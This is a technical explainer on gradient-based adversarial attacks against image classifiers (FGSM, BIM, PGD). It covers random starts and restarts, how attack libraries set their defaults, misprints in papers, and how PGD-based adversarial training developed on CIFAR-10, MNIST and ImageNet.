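The same paper has a less noticed comparison on CIFAR-10, which includes FGSM with a small random step in front of it, as Tramèr and colleagues had proposed. These are accuracies at ε = 8 for the larger of two networks:

| Training | FGSM | Random step, then FGSM | PGD, 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 32.7% | 25.1% | 4.1% |
| FGSM images | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
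| PGD images | 56.1% | 60.3% | 50.0% |

The random step made the attack stronger on the ordinary network and weaker on the PGD-trained one. It made no difference on the network trained with FGSM images, which had severe gradient masking, while a seven-step attack reduced that network's accuracy to zero. So a random step can help an attack escape some masked regions, as it did on ImageNet, but it doesn't do so reliably.

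Wang and Zhang ran the cleanest comparison for multi-step attacks. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks, all of which they had trained on single-step attacks with random starts, using one-step and seven-step attacks that began either at the clean image or at a uniformly random point. Accuracy at ε = 8 was:

| Attack used in training | One step, clean start | One step, random start | Seven steps, clean start | Seven steps, random start |
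|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.8% | 63.6% | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Towards the least likely class | 46.6% | 56.6% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Towards the most confusing class | 62.6% | 70.2% | 46.8% | 48.4% |

The random start weakened the one-step attack by 8 to 10 points and the seven-step attack by less than 2. Most of this difference comes from how far the steps can move a pixel value. After a uniform start, a single step of size 8 reaches the correct limit only for pixel values that began on the correct side of their clean values, and on a linear loss the attack gains 75% of what FGSM gains. Seven steps of size 2 can move a pixel value by 14 levels in a ball that is 16 levels wide. Only one pixel value in eight starts too far away to reach its limit, so on the same loss the attack gets 98% of the possible gain, and more steps remove the remaining disadvantage.

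When a network has learned to mask its gradient, a one-step attack is unreliable with or without a random start. Wang and Zhang also trained a network on FGSM images without random starts. It scored 99.1% under FGSM, far above its clean accuracy of 55.2%, because it had learned to infer the true label from the perturbation. Adding a random start to the attack reduced its accuracy to 68.6%, but a seven-step attack reduced it to zero with or without the random start.

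In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) started each attack they compared from either the clean image or a random point, whichever left the lower accuracy. They used a random start for PGD and the clean image for two variants that step along the gradient itself instead of its sign. The starting point did not affect the share of pixel values that finished at their limits. Wang and Zhang conclude that a random start has very little effect on a multi-step attack, especially one with many steps. A random start is useful mainly because it makes restarts possible.

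### More restarts or more steps?

An attacker with a fixed amount of computation can use it for several short runs or one long one. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) compared the two on the robust CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group had published. The network's accuracy was 47.04% after one run of 20 steps, 45.21% after ten such runs, and 45.29% after one run of 100 steps. The long run lowered accuracy nearly as much as the ten short ones, with half as many gradient computations.

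Their own attack moves each pixel value by a separate random amount at every step, between zero and twice the usual step size. This breaks loops like the one in the single-pixel example, where a step left of 0.3 and then a step right of 0.45 would carry the pixel past the misleading stretch. With 20 steps, the attack reduced accuracy on the CIFAR-10 network to 45.92%, about 1.1 points lower than PGD did with the same number of gradients. The advantage nearly vanished at 100 steps (45.20% against 45.29% for PGD), but on MNIST it remained after 500 steps (91.00% against 91.91%).

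*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) reports a similar result for an attack that chooses each direction by combining the current gradient with earlier directions. Five random starts of 100 steps had almost the same success rate as one deterministic run of 500 steps. Random starts add little when an attack's updates already cover varied parts of the ball.

### Starts that look different only to the eye

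Uniform random starts may differ less than they seem to. An image has thousands of pixel values, and the effects of small random changes to them mostly cancel in the network's output. Adversarial training reduces the differences further, because it teaches a network to ignore small changes. In *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) compared the gradients at different uniform starts on a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training. The average cosine similarity was 0.90, so most runs started in nearly the same direction.

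Their remedy is to spread the starts out in the space of the network's logits. For each restart, the attacker

1. draws a uniform random point in the ball,
2. gives every class a random weight between −1 and 1,
3. takes two sign steps of size ε that raise the weighted sum of the logits, and
4. runs PGD from there.

The two extra steps, which required two gradient computations, made the starts about seventeen times as far apart in the logits and lowered the cosine similarity of the gradients at those starts to 0.67.

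Tashiro and colleagues then attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences at ε = 8. Going from one run of ordinary PGD to twenty reduced accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Replacing the uniform starts with diversified ones, still with twenty runs, reduced it by a further 0.8 to 17.0 points. The largest effect was on a defence called feature scattering, whose accuracy was 59.7% after one run, 56.5% after twenty uniform starts and 39.5% after twenty diversified ones. Testing this defence only with uniform starts would have badly overestimated its robustness.

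On the networks from Mądry's group, the gains were smaller. Twenty diversified starts left accuracy at 44.32% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.03% for uniform starts, and at 90.06% on MNIST, compared with 90.31%. After tuning, the attack reached 43.99% on CIFAR-10 with 3,200 gradients per image, while Gowal and colleagues' well-tuned PGD had needed 180,000 to reach 44.51%. The tuned version also changed the step sizes, so that saving can't be attributed to the better starts alone. On MNIST, 1,000 restarts of 1,050 steps left accuracy at 88.13%, slightly below the 88.21% for tuned PGD.

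Later attacks use more information to choose the starting direction. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), an attack called A³ replaces the random direction in the logits with one based on perturbations that have already caused misclassifications.

### Where restarts matter most

Restarts change little on an undefended network, because the first run already succeeds. In SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for a software library of attacks, one run of 20 steps at ε = 4 lowers accuracy on 20 CIFAR-10 images from 95% to zero, so two more runs cannot lower it further. The tutorial also shows how to combine several runs by keeping the attacked version of each image with the highest loss.

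At the other extreme are defences that make the loss bumpy. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied two cheap defences on MNIST that regularise a network's logits during training, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. They attacked 1,000 digits at ε = 0.3, and the accuracies were as follows:

| Defence | 40 small steps, one run | 200 large steps, one run | 200 large steps, 10,000 runs |
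|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

The first column uses the default MNIST settings of the time. Against logit squeezing, tuning the step size and the number of steps removed about 32 points of apparent robustness, and the restarts removed another 34. Against adversarial training, the same restarts removed fewer than 5. Histograms of the final losses explain the difference. For some digits, only a small share of the 10,000 runs on the network with clean logit pairing reached a loss high enough to guarantee a wrong label, so an attacker needed a lucky start. Mądry and colleagues had instead seen final losses cluster tightly. The effect also depends on the data. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16, one well-tuned run already reduced logit squeezing to 7.0% accuracy, and 100 restarts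 reduced it to 1.7%.

More starting points don't help an attack when the gradient is useless throughout the ball. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network whose cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. PGD left its accuracy at 90.2% with either of two step sizes. When they divided the logits by a million, PGD cut accuracy to 12.9% with the smaller step size and 2.5% with the larger one. Their own attack, which doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, cut it to 0.3%. It starts its first run at the clean image and uses random points only for later runs, a sensible compromise because a single random start adds little.

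They also ran PGD with 100 restarts under an L2 budget on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. In the worst case, PGD left accuracy 64.8 percentage points higher than the best attack did. They attribute PGD's failures under L2 budgets to gradient masking in the MNIST network trained with L∞ adversarial training.

This weakens a common argument in papers on defences. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that its defence's accuracy barely changes with many restarts and takes this as a sign that there is no gradient masking. A drop under restarts reveals a problem, but steady accuracy is weaker evidence, since a network with vanishing gradients would also show it. Feature scattering lost only 3 points to ordinary restarts and then 17 to better ones.

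Restarts are more useful for checking whether a comparison holds up. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use standard attention, the mechanism a network uses to weigh the parts of its input against each other, with models that use a newer form. Three random starts per image raised the attack's success rate on both kinds of model, and those with the newer form were still more vulnerable at small budgets.

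Random restarts need an extra precaution when the network's output is itself random. The 2023 defence adds noise inside the network and can decline to classify an image, so even a clean image will eventually fail if submitted often enough. Twenty restarts would give the noise twenty chances to cause a failure that would be wrongly credited to the attack. The defence's designers avoided this by fixing the set of noise vectors for each attack before running the restarts.

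## When a paper says BIM, I-FGSM or PGD, which attack did it run?

BIM and I-FGSM both name the multi-step attack that starts at the clean image. Some papers that use the name I-FGSM set the step size to ε/T, as Dong and colleagues did, but the loop is the same. PGD is ambiguous. Some researchers use it for any attack that takes gradient steps and projects the image back onto the allowed set, including BIM. Others use it only for an attack that starts at a random point, so BIM is a different attack.

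### Where the two meanings come from

Both meanings of PGD go back to the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. They called the attack FGSM^k, for k steps of FGSM, and identified it with projected gradient descent. Their printed formula has no random start but their experiments use one, so a reader who follows the formula will count BIM as PGD, while one who follows the experiments will expect a random start.

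Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, avoided the problem at one point by describing the attack as the basic iterative method "applied to randomly chosen starting points". Their library named the attack MadryEtAl and let the user switch the initial random perturbation on or off. Later in the report, though, they described PGD as restarting from many points in the ball, which Mądry and colleagues did in only some of their experiments.

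*Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020) gives BIM and PGD separate formulas, and the PGD formula begins by adding uniform noise to the image. But the paper's sample code for PGD turns the noise off and takes two steps of size ε/2, so it runs BIM.

*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) contradicts itself within two paragraphs. It first describes its BIM as PGD with an L∞ budget and no random start, and says that BIM projects the image onto the ball at each step. It then says the main difference between the two attacks is that PGD projects. It also describes the original BIM as aimed at the least likely class, which confuses it with the other iterative attack in the 2016 paper.

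### What the libraries run by default

Many researchers run an attack from a software library, and any setting they don't choose keeps its default value. The table compares the L∞ defaults in four libraries, taken from the TensorFlow code of CleverHans, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion*, Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* for version 2.3.0, Foolbox's newer documentation, and the code of Torchattacks. The last column is the step size times the number of steps, which is the farthest a pixel value could move if it never reached a limit.

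| Library | Attack name | Random start | ε | α | Steps | Farthest travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | PGD | yes | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.7ε |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | BIM | no | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 33ε |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | PGD | no | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | 33ε |
| Foolbox 2.3.0 | BIM | no | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.7ε |
| Foolbox 2.3.0 | PGD | no | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3ε |
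| Foolbox 2.3.0 | RandomPGD | yes | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.3ε |
| Foolbox, newer | BIM | no | user's choice | ε/5 | 10 | 2ε |
| Foolbox, newer | PGD | yes | user's choice | ε/30 | 40 | 1.3ε |
| Torchattacks | BIM | no | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5ε |
| Torchattacks | PGD | yes | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5ε |

Switching off the random start turns CleverHans's PGD into BIM. In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, BIM and PGD are the same attack unless the user asks for random starts, so a paper that reports PGD with the toolbox's defaults ran BIM. But the toolbox's version of Auto-PGD, a PGD variant by Croce and Hein, makes five random starts by default.

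Foolbox changed what PGD means between versions. In 2.3.0, PGD starts at the clean image, and a user who wants a random start has to call RandomPGD. In the newer version, PGD starts at a random point. By default, the old version also runs a binary search over ε and the step size, keeping their ratio fixed, to find the smallest perturbation that fools the model. This default matters more than the starting point. It treats the user's ε only as a first guess, so someone who wants robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 has to turn the search off.

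In Torchattacks, BIM and PGD differ only in the starting point. If the user sets the number of steps to zero, BIM calculates it with Kurakin and colleagues' rule, rounded down. That rule assumes steps of size 1, but the default step size in Torchattacks is 2. At ε = 8 the rule gives ten steps regardless of step size, so each pixel value can travel 20 levels instead of 10.

Other libraries also vary. Captum, a PyTorch library for interpreting models, includes a PGD function that leaves the random start off by default and requires the user to supply the budget, step size and number of steps. The name BIM is still used in MATLAB, whose R2026a release added options for it. MathWorks' *AdversarialOptionsBIM* lists settings for the step size and number of iterations but none for a random start.

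The defaults also differ in how much of the ball the attack can search. After a uniform random start, a pixel value may have to travel up to 2ε to reach the opposite limit. With the newer Foolbox's 40 steps of ε/30, a third of the pixel values start too far from a given limit to reach it. The share is one sixth with CleverHans's ten steps and zero with Torchattacks' defaults. Foolbox's settings have a good precedent in the 40-step attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST, but they restrict the search more than the other two defaults do.

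Most of the default budgets are a poor fit for photographs. An ε of 0.3, the usual MNIST budget on a 0 to 1 scale, equals about 77 of the 255 brightness levels in a colour photograph. Torchattacks' default is 8 levels. Comparing two libraries with their default budgets could therefore give one attacker almost ten times the budget of the other.

### Same settings, different results

Implementations of the same attack can give different results even when every setting matches. *Foolbox* (2017) notes that they often differ in many details, which makes their results hard to compare. As a small example, SecML-Torch's tutorial *Targeted vs. Untargeted PGD attacks* runs PGD on five CIFAR-10 images through three implementations (SecML-Torch's own, Foolbox's and that of another library, AdvLib) with the same budget, step size and number of steps, and without a random start.

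At ε = 0.1, the native and AdvLib versions fooled the network on all five images, and the Foolbox version on four. When the attack had to make the network answer "dog" at ε = 0.2, the first two again succeeded on all five images, but Foolbox's succeeded on only one. Five images are too few to show which library is better in general. But an attack that starts at the clean image involves no randomness, so three faithful implementations should produce almost the same images, and rounding errors are unlikely to explain a gap of four images out of five. The tutorial doesn't explain the gap. It also credits the attack to Mądry and colleagues but leaves out their random start, and its text specifies ten steps for the untargeted attack, while the code takes five.

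A paper's attack settings rarely show which labels the attack used. CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox both use the model's own predictions if the user doesn't pass the true labels. An untargeted attack then pushes a misclassified image away from its wrong label, and may push it into the right class. That image would count as correct after the attack, even though the model got the clean version wrong. Evaluators can avoid this by counting only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

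### Misprints that change the attack

BIM needs two numbers, the budget ε and the smaller step size α. Several papers print ε in both places. Ergezer, Duong and colleagues (2024), in *One Noise to Rule Them All*, give BIM's update as

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

so that every step spans the whole budget. The effect is easy to see in the two-pixel example, where the loss is 2a + b − 3ab, the budget is 1, and BIM with α = 0.25 reached the maximum of 4 in eight steps. With α = 1 the attack does this:

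| Step | Starting point | Gradient there | Signs | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | +, + | (1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (−1, −2) | −, − | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | +, + | (1, 1) | 0 |

The attack alternates between FGSM's image and the clean image, so it returns FGSM's image after an odd number of steps and the clean image after an even number, such as the twenty steps that Kurakin and colleagues used at ε = 16. A random start only partly fixes this, because with α = 1 the attack reaches the best corner from about 44% of starting points.

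On a real image, not every pixel would flip at every step, but the oversized step still removes BIM's advantage over FGSM. When the attack starts from the clean image, each pixel value can only be its clean value or one of its two limits, so the attack can't make small corrections.

Ergezer and colleagues' results look odd, because BIM normally does better than FGSM when the attacker has full access to the model. On the images for which they computed the noise, their average score for the true class fell from 0.70 to 0.19 under FGSM at a noise level of 5%, but only to 0.57 under BIM. The printed formula may not be the cause. They say BIM's noise looked smoother than that of the other attacks, which is more consistent with steps that were too small or too few than with steps of size ε. They don't state BIM's step size or number of steps, so a reader can't tell which attack they ran.

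The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) contains a more confusing version of the misprint. Its definition of Clip lets a pixel value rise by at most ξ but fall by at most ε. Its formula for BIM then clips with ξ and steps by ε. This could mean that ξ is the budget and ε the step size, but then a pixel value could never fall by more than one step in total. The formula for the least-likely-class method uses ε for both the budget and the step size, which rules out that interpretation. The formula for Dong and colleagues' momentum attack also uses steps of size ε instead of ε/T, but without clipping, so ten steps could change a pixel value by ten times the budget.

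Other errors are easier to catch. Ergezer and colleagues print a plus sign in the targeted version of FGSM, which would raise the loss for the target class and move the image away from it. Papernot and colleagues leave the sign function out of FGSM. In the three-pixel example, with gradient (2.0, −0.5, 0.1) and ε = 0.1, their formula would change the pixels by 0.2, −0.05 and 0.01. The first change is twice the budget, and the last is a tenth of it.

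A misprint in a paper doesn't mean that its code has the same mistake. But anyone who implements the attack from a formula with ε in place of α will get no error message, and the model will look more robust than it is.

### What "PGD-20" leaves out

Papers on defences usually shorten the attack to a name and a number. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps, and FGSM^k with k = 20 means the same loop. Some papers add a second number for the restarts, so PGD-50-10 is ten runs of 50 steps. The number of steps shows how much compute the attack used, but it is only a rough guide to the attack's strength, because two attacks labelled PGD-20 can use different step sizes. With Foolbox's newer default of α = ε/30, 20 steps move a pixel value by at most two thirds of ε, so an attack that starts at the clean image can't reach the edge of the ball. With Torchattacks' α = ε/4, a pixel can reach its limit in four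 steps, which leaves sixteen for changing direction.

Papernot and colleagues ask researchers to report the version of the library, the attack and the value of every setting. Their sample sentence reports FGSM with ε = 0.3 on version 2.1.0, and that is nearly enough for FGSM, which has only one setting of consequence. For a multi-step attack, someone who wants to repeat the test needs considerably more:

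- the type of budget, its size ε, and the scale of the pixel values
- the step size α and the number of steps
- the starting point, and for a random start the distribution it came from
- the number of restarts and the rule for combining them
- the loss, and the label or target class that the attack used
- whether the attack stopped at the first wrong label or searched over ε
- the library and its version, or the code itself

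The model, preprocessing and choice of test images also belong in the report, since CleverHans supplies neither datasets nor preprocessing. The CleverHans version matters because a bug fix can change the results. Papernot and colleagues raise the first digit of the version number whenever they fix a bug that affects any benchmark figure, and they advise against comparing results across such a change.

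A complete description fits in two sentences, such as "We ran PGD under an L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 on pixels between 0 and 1, with 20 steps of α = 2/255 on the cross-entropy loss for the true label. We used five uniform random starts and counted an image as misclassified if any run changed its label." A reader can calculate from this that the attack took 100 gradients per image. Without the random starts, the attack would be BIM.

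## How did PGD become the standard attack in adversarial training?

Adversarial training attacks the training images while the network is learning, then updates the weights on the attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM on MNIST in 2014. Two groups later tried it with multi-step attacks, one in 2016 and one in 2017, and got opposite results.

### The ImageNet attempt of 2016

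Kurakin and colleagues were the first to apply adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 on 50 machines, each of which processed 32 images at a time and replaced 16 of them with attacked versions made from the network's current weights. An attacked image counted 0.3 times as much in the loss as a clean one, so attacked images made up about 23% of the total weight. Networks trained at a single ε resisted only attacks at that ε, so they drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for every image.

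They compared several one-step attacks and chose step l.l., the single step towards the least likely class. These are top-1 accuracies at ε = 16, with the two multi-step columns measured slightly earlier in training:

| Training | Clean images | Step l.l. | BIM | Iterative least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 29.5% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| With step l.l. images | 77.6% | 73.9% | 23.2% | 1.5% |

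Training on one-step images made the network almost as accurate on new one-step images as on clean ones, and lowered its clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. But it gave no useful protection against the multi-step attacks, and the network did slightly worse under BIM than a normally trained one. Tramèr and colleagues later found that much of the apparent resistance to one-step attacks came from gradient masking.

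Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on images from iterative attacks and "were unable to gain any benefits out of it". Training took a lot of computation, the network did not become robust, and its clean accuracy fell significantly. They suspected that robustness to so many possible perturbations might require much larger models, and their experiments gave some support for this. When they varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to twice the usual number, the larger networks benefited more from adversarial training. But even the largest was far less accurate against iterative attacks than on clean images.

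### How the true label leaked

In the same experiments, a network trained on FGSM images labelled 88.7% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 8 but only 76.6% of clean images, so FGSM was clearly not working as an attack on that network.

Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation contains information about that label. They say a label has leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding adversarial image made without it.

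A linear classifier with two classes shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes the score w·x and predicts "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. FGSM then subtracts ε · sign(w) from every cat picture and adds it to every dog picture. The change to each pixel is small, but the pattern is the same on every picture of a class, so a network with some spare capacity could learn to recognise it and infer the class from it. In a deep network the pattern differs from image to image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that one-step perturbations are still simple and predictable enough to recognise.

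The effect disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. A network trained on step l.l. images scored 73.4% on such images at ε = 8, below its clean accuracy of 77.3%. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their results vary more. The network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on MNIST also leaked labels, but on only 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, too few to notice among its errors.

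Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against testing robustness with one-step attacks that use the true label, and recommended using the network's own predicted label instead. But the predicted label worked poorly for training. In a shorter comparison at ε = 16, a network trained on images made with the predicted label had 40.0% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 36.7% for an ordinary network and 72.5% for one trained on single steps towards a random class.

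### Minimising the worst-case loss

Mądry and colleagues began with a statement of what a robust network should achieve. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. They replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

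In this min-max formulation, the inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the trainer's. Such problems go back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics in the 1940s. Two earlier groups had applied a version of this one to neural networks, but with one-step attacks.

The formulation also guarantees that no allowed perturbation can change an image's label if the highest loss anywhere in the image's ball is below 0.69. PGD finds only a lower bound on that highest loss, so a low loss under PGD is evidence of robustness but not proof.

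Training the network also requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem shows that one can compute this gradient by finding the worst perturbation, holding it fixed, and taking the ordinary gradient there, even though changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ = 2, the image is a single pixel with value 1, and the loss is 5 − θ(1 + δ), with δ between −0.1 and 0.1. The worst perturbation is δ = −0.1, where the loss is 3.2. For any positive θ, the worst-case loss is 5 − 0.9θ, so its slope is −0.9. Holding δ at −0.1 and differentiating with respect to θ also gives −0.9. An attack that returned δ = 0 would instead give −1, the slope of the loss on the unperturbed image.

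The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximiser, and neither assumption holds when a network is trained with PGD. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images fell steadily. This suggests that the gradients were good enough for training.

For each batch of images, the training loop runs a few steps of PGD from a random start, keeping the weights fixed. It then computes the loss on the attacked images with their true labels and updates the weights once.

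Madry et al. used one random start per image during training, even though restarts make the attack stronger in testing. Training passes through the dataset many times, and each image gets a new start on every pass, so restarting within a batch would repeat work that the next pass does anyway.

### The CIFAR-10 model

For CIFAR-10 they trained a network ten times as wide as a standard one, at ε = 8 with seven steps of size 2. They trained only on attacked images. These are its accuracies on the test set:

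| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images but only 4.1% under the seven-step attack. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised robust accuracy by 46. Robust accuracy was 4.2 points lower under twenty steps than under seven, which shows that the training attack often failed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory". Later attacks have lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy only to about 44%.

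PGD training became standard in large part because it held up against later attacks. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu et al., 2019) reports that when other researchers broke a series of published defences in 2018, PGD training was among the few that withstood the attacks. The paper also lists ten defences that build on PGD training or use PGD images during training.

### Why it worked in 2017 and not in 2016

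The two experiments differed in several ways. Kurakin and colleagues trained on 1,000 classes with a budget of up to 16, mixed clean and attacked images in each batch, and used no random start. Mądry and colleagues trained on ten classes with a budget of 8, using only attacked images and a random start.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) tested part of this in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They returned to Inception v3 and ImageNet and trained on batches that mixed clean images with images attacked by PGD, including the random start. The training converged, but accuracy under the strongest of their targeted attacks at budgets up to ε = 16 was only 3.9%, compared with 1.5% for the 2016 network. So the lack of a random start cannot explain the 2016 network's low accuracy, which is consistent with Wang and Zhang's finding that a random start hardly changes the strength of a multi-step attack.

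Network size is a better candidate explanation. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues kept doubling the size of a small network. The smallest versions could learn to classify clean digits accurately, but when trained with PGD they gave the same answer for every digit. Separating the balls around the images requires a more complicated boundary between the classes than separating the images themselves. Inception v3 may likewise have been too small for 1,000 classes at ε = 16.

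The evidence on mixed batches is weaker. The min-max objective contains only worst-case images, and a network with limited capacity might fit clean images at the expense of attacked ones. But when Kurakin and colleagues filled their batches entirely with attacked images, accuracy on step l.l. images at ε = 16 rose only from 75.4% to 75.8%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.3%. They used one-step images, which a network can resist by masking its gradient, so the result may not apply to PGD. Kannan and colleagues also got better results with mixed batches.

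The dataset and budget matter. Robust ImageNet models are now usually built for ε = 4, a quarter of the 2016 budget, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 of them on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. But training at ε = 16 can work on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues trained a network at that budget, using 128 GPUs according to Shafahi and colleagues, and it kept 41.7% accuracy against attacks with random targets. No experiment here changed one factor at a time, so we can say only that the 2016 failure probably came from a hard task combined with too small a network.

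### Paying for the attack

A PGD step takes about as much computation as a weight update, so training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. That is 8 times for the 7-step CIFAR-10 recipe and 41 times for the 40-step MNIST recipe.

Adversarial training on ImageNet took Kannan and colleagues about six days on 53 machines with one GPU each. They also added a penalty for differences between the logits of a clean image and its attacked version, which seemed to raise accuracy on attacked images from 3.9% to 27.9%. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) lists this among the defences that stronger attacks later defeated.

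Shafahi and colleagues found a way to save most of the computation. One backward pass can compute the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels together, and standard PGD training throws one of the two away each time. Their "free" training uses both:

1. Run the batch, with the current perturbation added, forward and backward through the network once.
2. Update the weights with one gradient, and move the perturbation by ε along the sign of the other, clipping it to the budget.
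3. Do this m times on the same batch, then go on to the next batch and start from the perturbation left over from the last one.

Training makes m times fewer passes through the dataset, so the total computation stays about the same as in ordinary training. Shafahi and colleagues compared the results on CIFAR-10 with the network that Mądry's group had published:

| Training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
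|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched PGD training in a seventh of the time. On ImageNet it took two days on four GPUs and produced a model with 40% accuracy under PGD. Free training apparently works even though the weights change between attack steps, so the attack never finishes against a fixed network.

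### One step with a random start

Wong and colleagues suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbation did not start at zero. If so, a random start might be enough to make one-step training work. For each image, they drew a uniform random point in the ball, took one FGSM step of size α from there, clipped the result to the ball and updated the weights.

They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. Every run in the table uses the same two general speed-ups, a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and lower-precision arithmetic:

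| Training attack | Clean images | PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Random start, α = 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, α = 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, α = 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The random start raised robust accuracy from zero to 44%, and a slightly larger step added two points. PGD training stayed 4.6 points ahead in Wong and colleagues' table, so the table does not quite support their conclusion that this one-step training was as effective. Their claim about speed has better support, since one-step training needed about 6 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy and seven-step PGD needed about 17.

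Most of the time saved over earlier work came from the speed-ups, which also make PGD faster. Mądry's original code took 4,966 minutes, or nearly three and a half days, on the same hardware.

On MNIST, the researchers checked small networks exactly with a method from formal verification. At ε = 0.1, they proved 96.8% of the test digits safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. On ImageNet, one-step training took 12 hours, compared with 52 hours for free training. Under PGD attack, both ImageNet networks were 43% accurate at ε = 2 and 30% to 31% accurate at ε = 4.

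### A collapse within one epoch

The two zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. During one-step training, a network becomes robust for a while, but then its accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to about zero, even though it still resists the one-step attack. The failure can't be detected from the training loss.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball, which fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

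These are signs that the network has learned to mask its gradient. Early in training, the gradient is nearly the same throughout the perturbation ball, so the one-step adversarial images are hard to classify and the network learns from them. Once the gradient starts to vary within the ball, those images become easy to classify, and training on them no longer teaches the network to resist stronger attacks.

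The collapse does not require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies small noise. When they set that filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71.

They also found that a random start only raises the ε at which training fails. With Wong and colleagues' settings, one-step training worked up to ε = 9 instead of ε = 6, but at ε = 10 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Free training and two-step PGD collapsed too, at larger budgets. On ImageNet at ε = 2 and 4, however, even plain FGSM training did not collapse, so the random start may have mattered less there than on CIFAR-10.

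Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the training images more varied, because FGSM always changes every pixel by exactly ε, while a random start also produces smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD but pushing every pixel change out to ±ε. The network was as robust as with ordinary PGD (50.64% against 50.48%), so the variety was not necessary.

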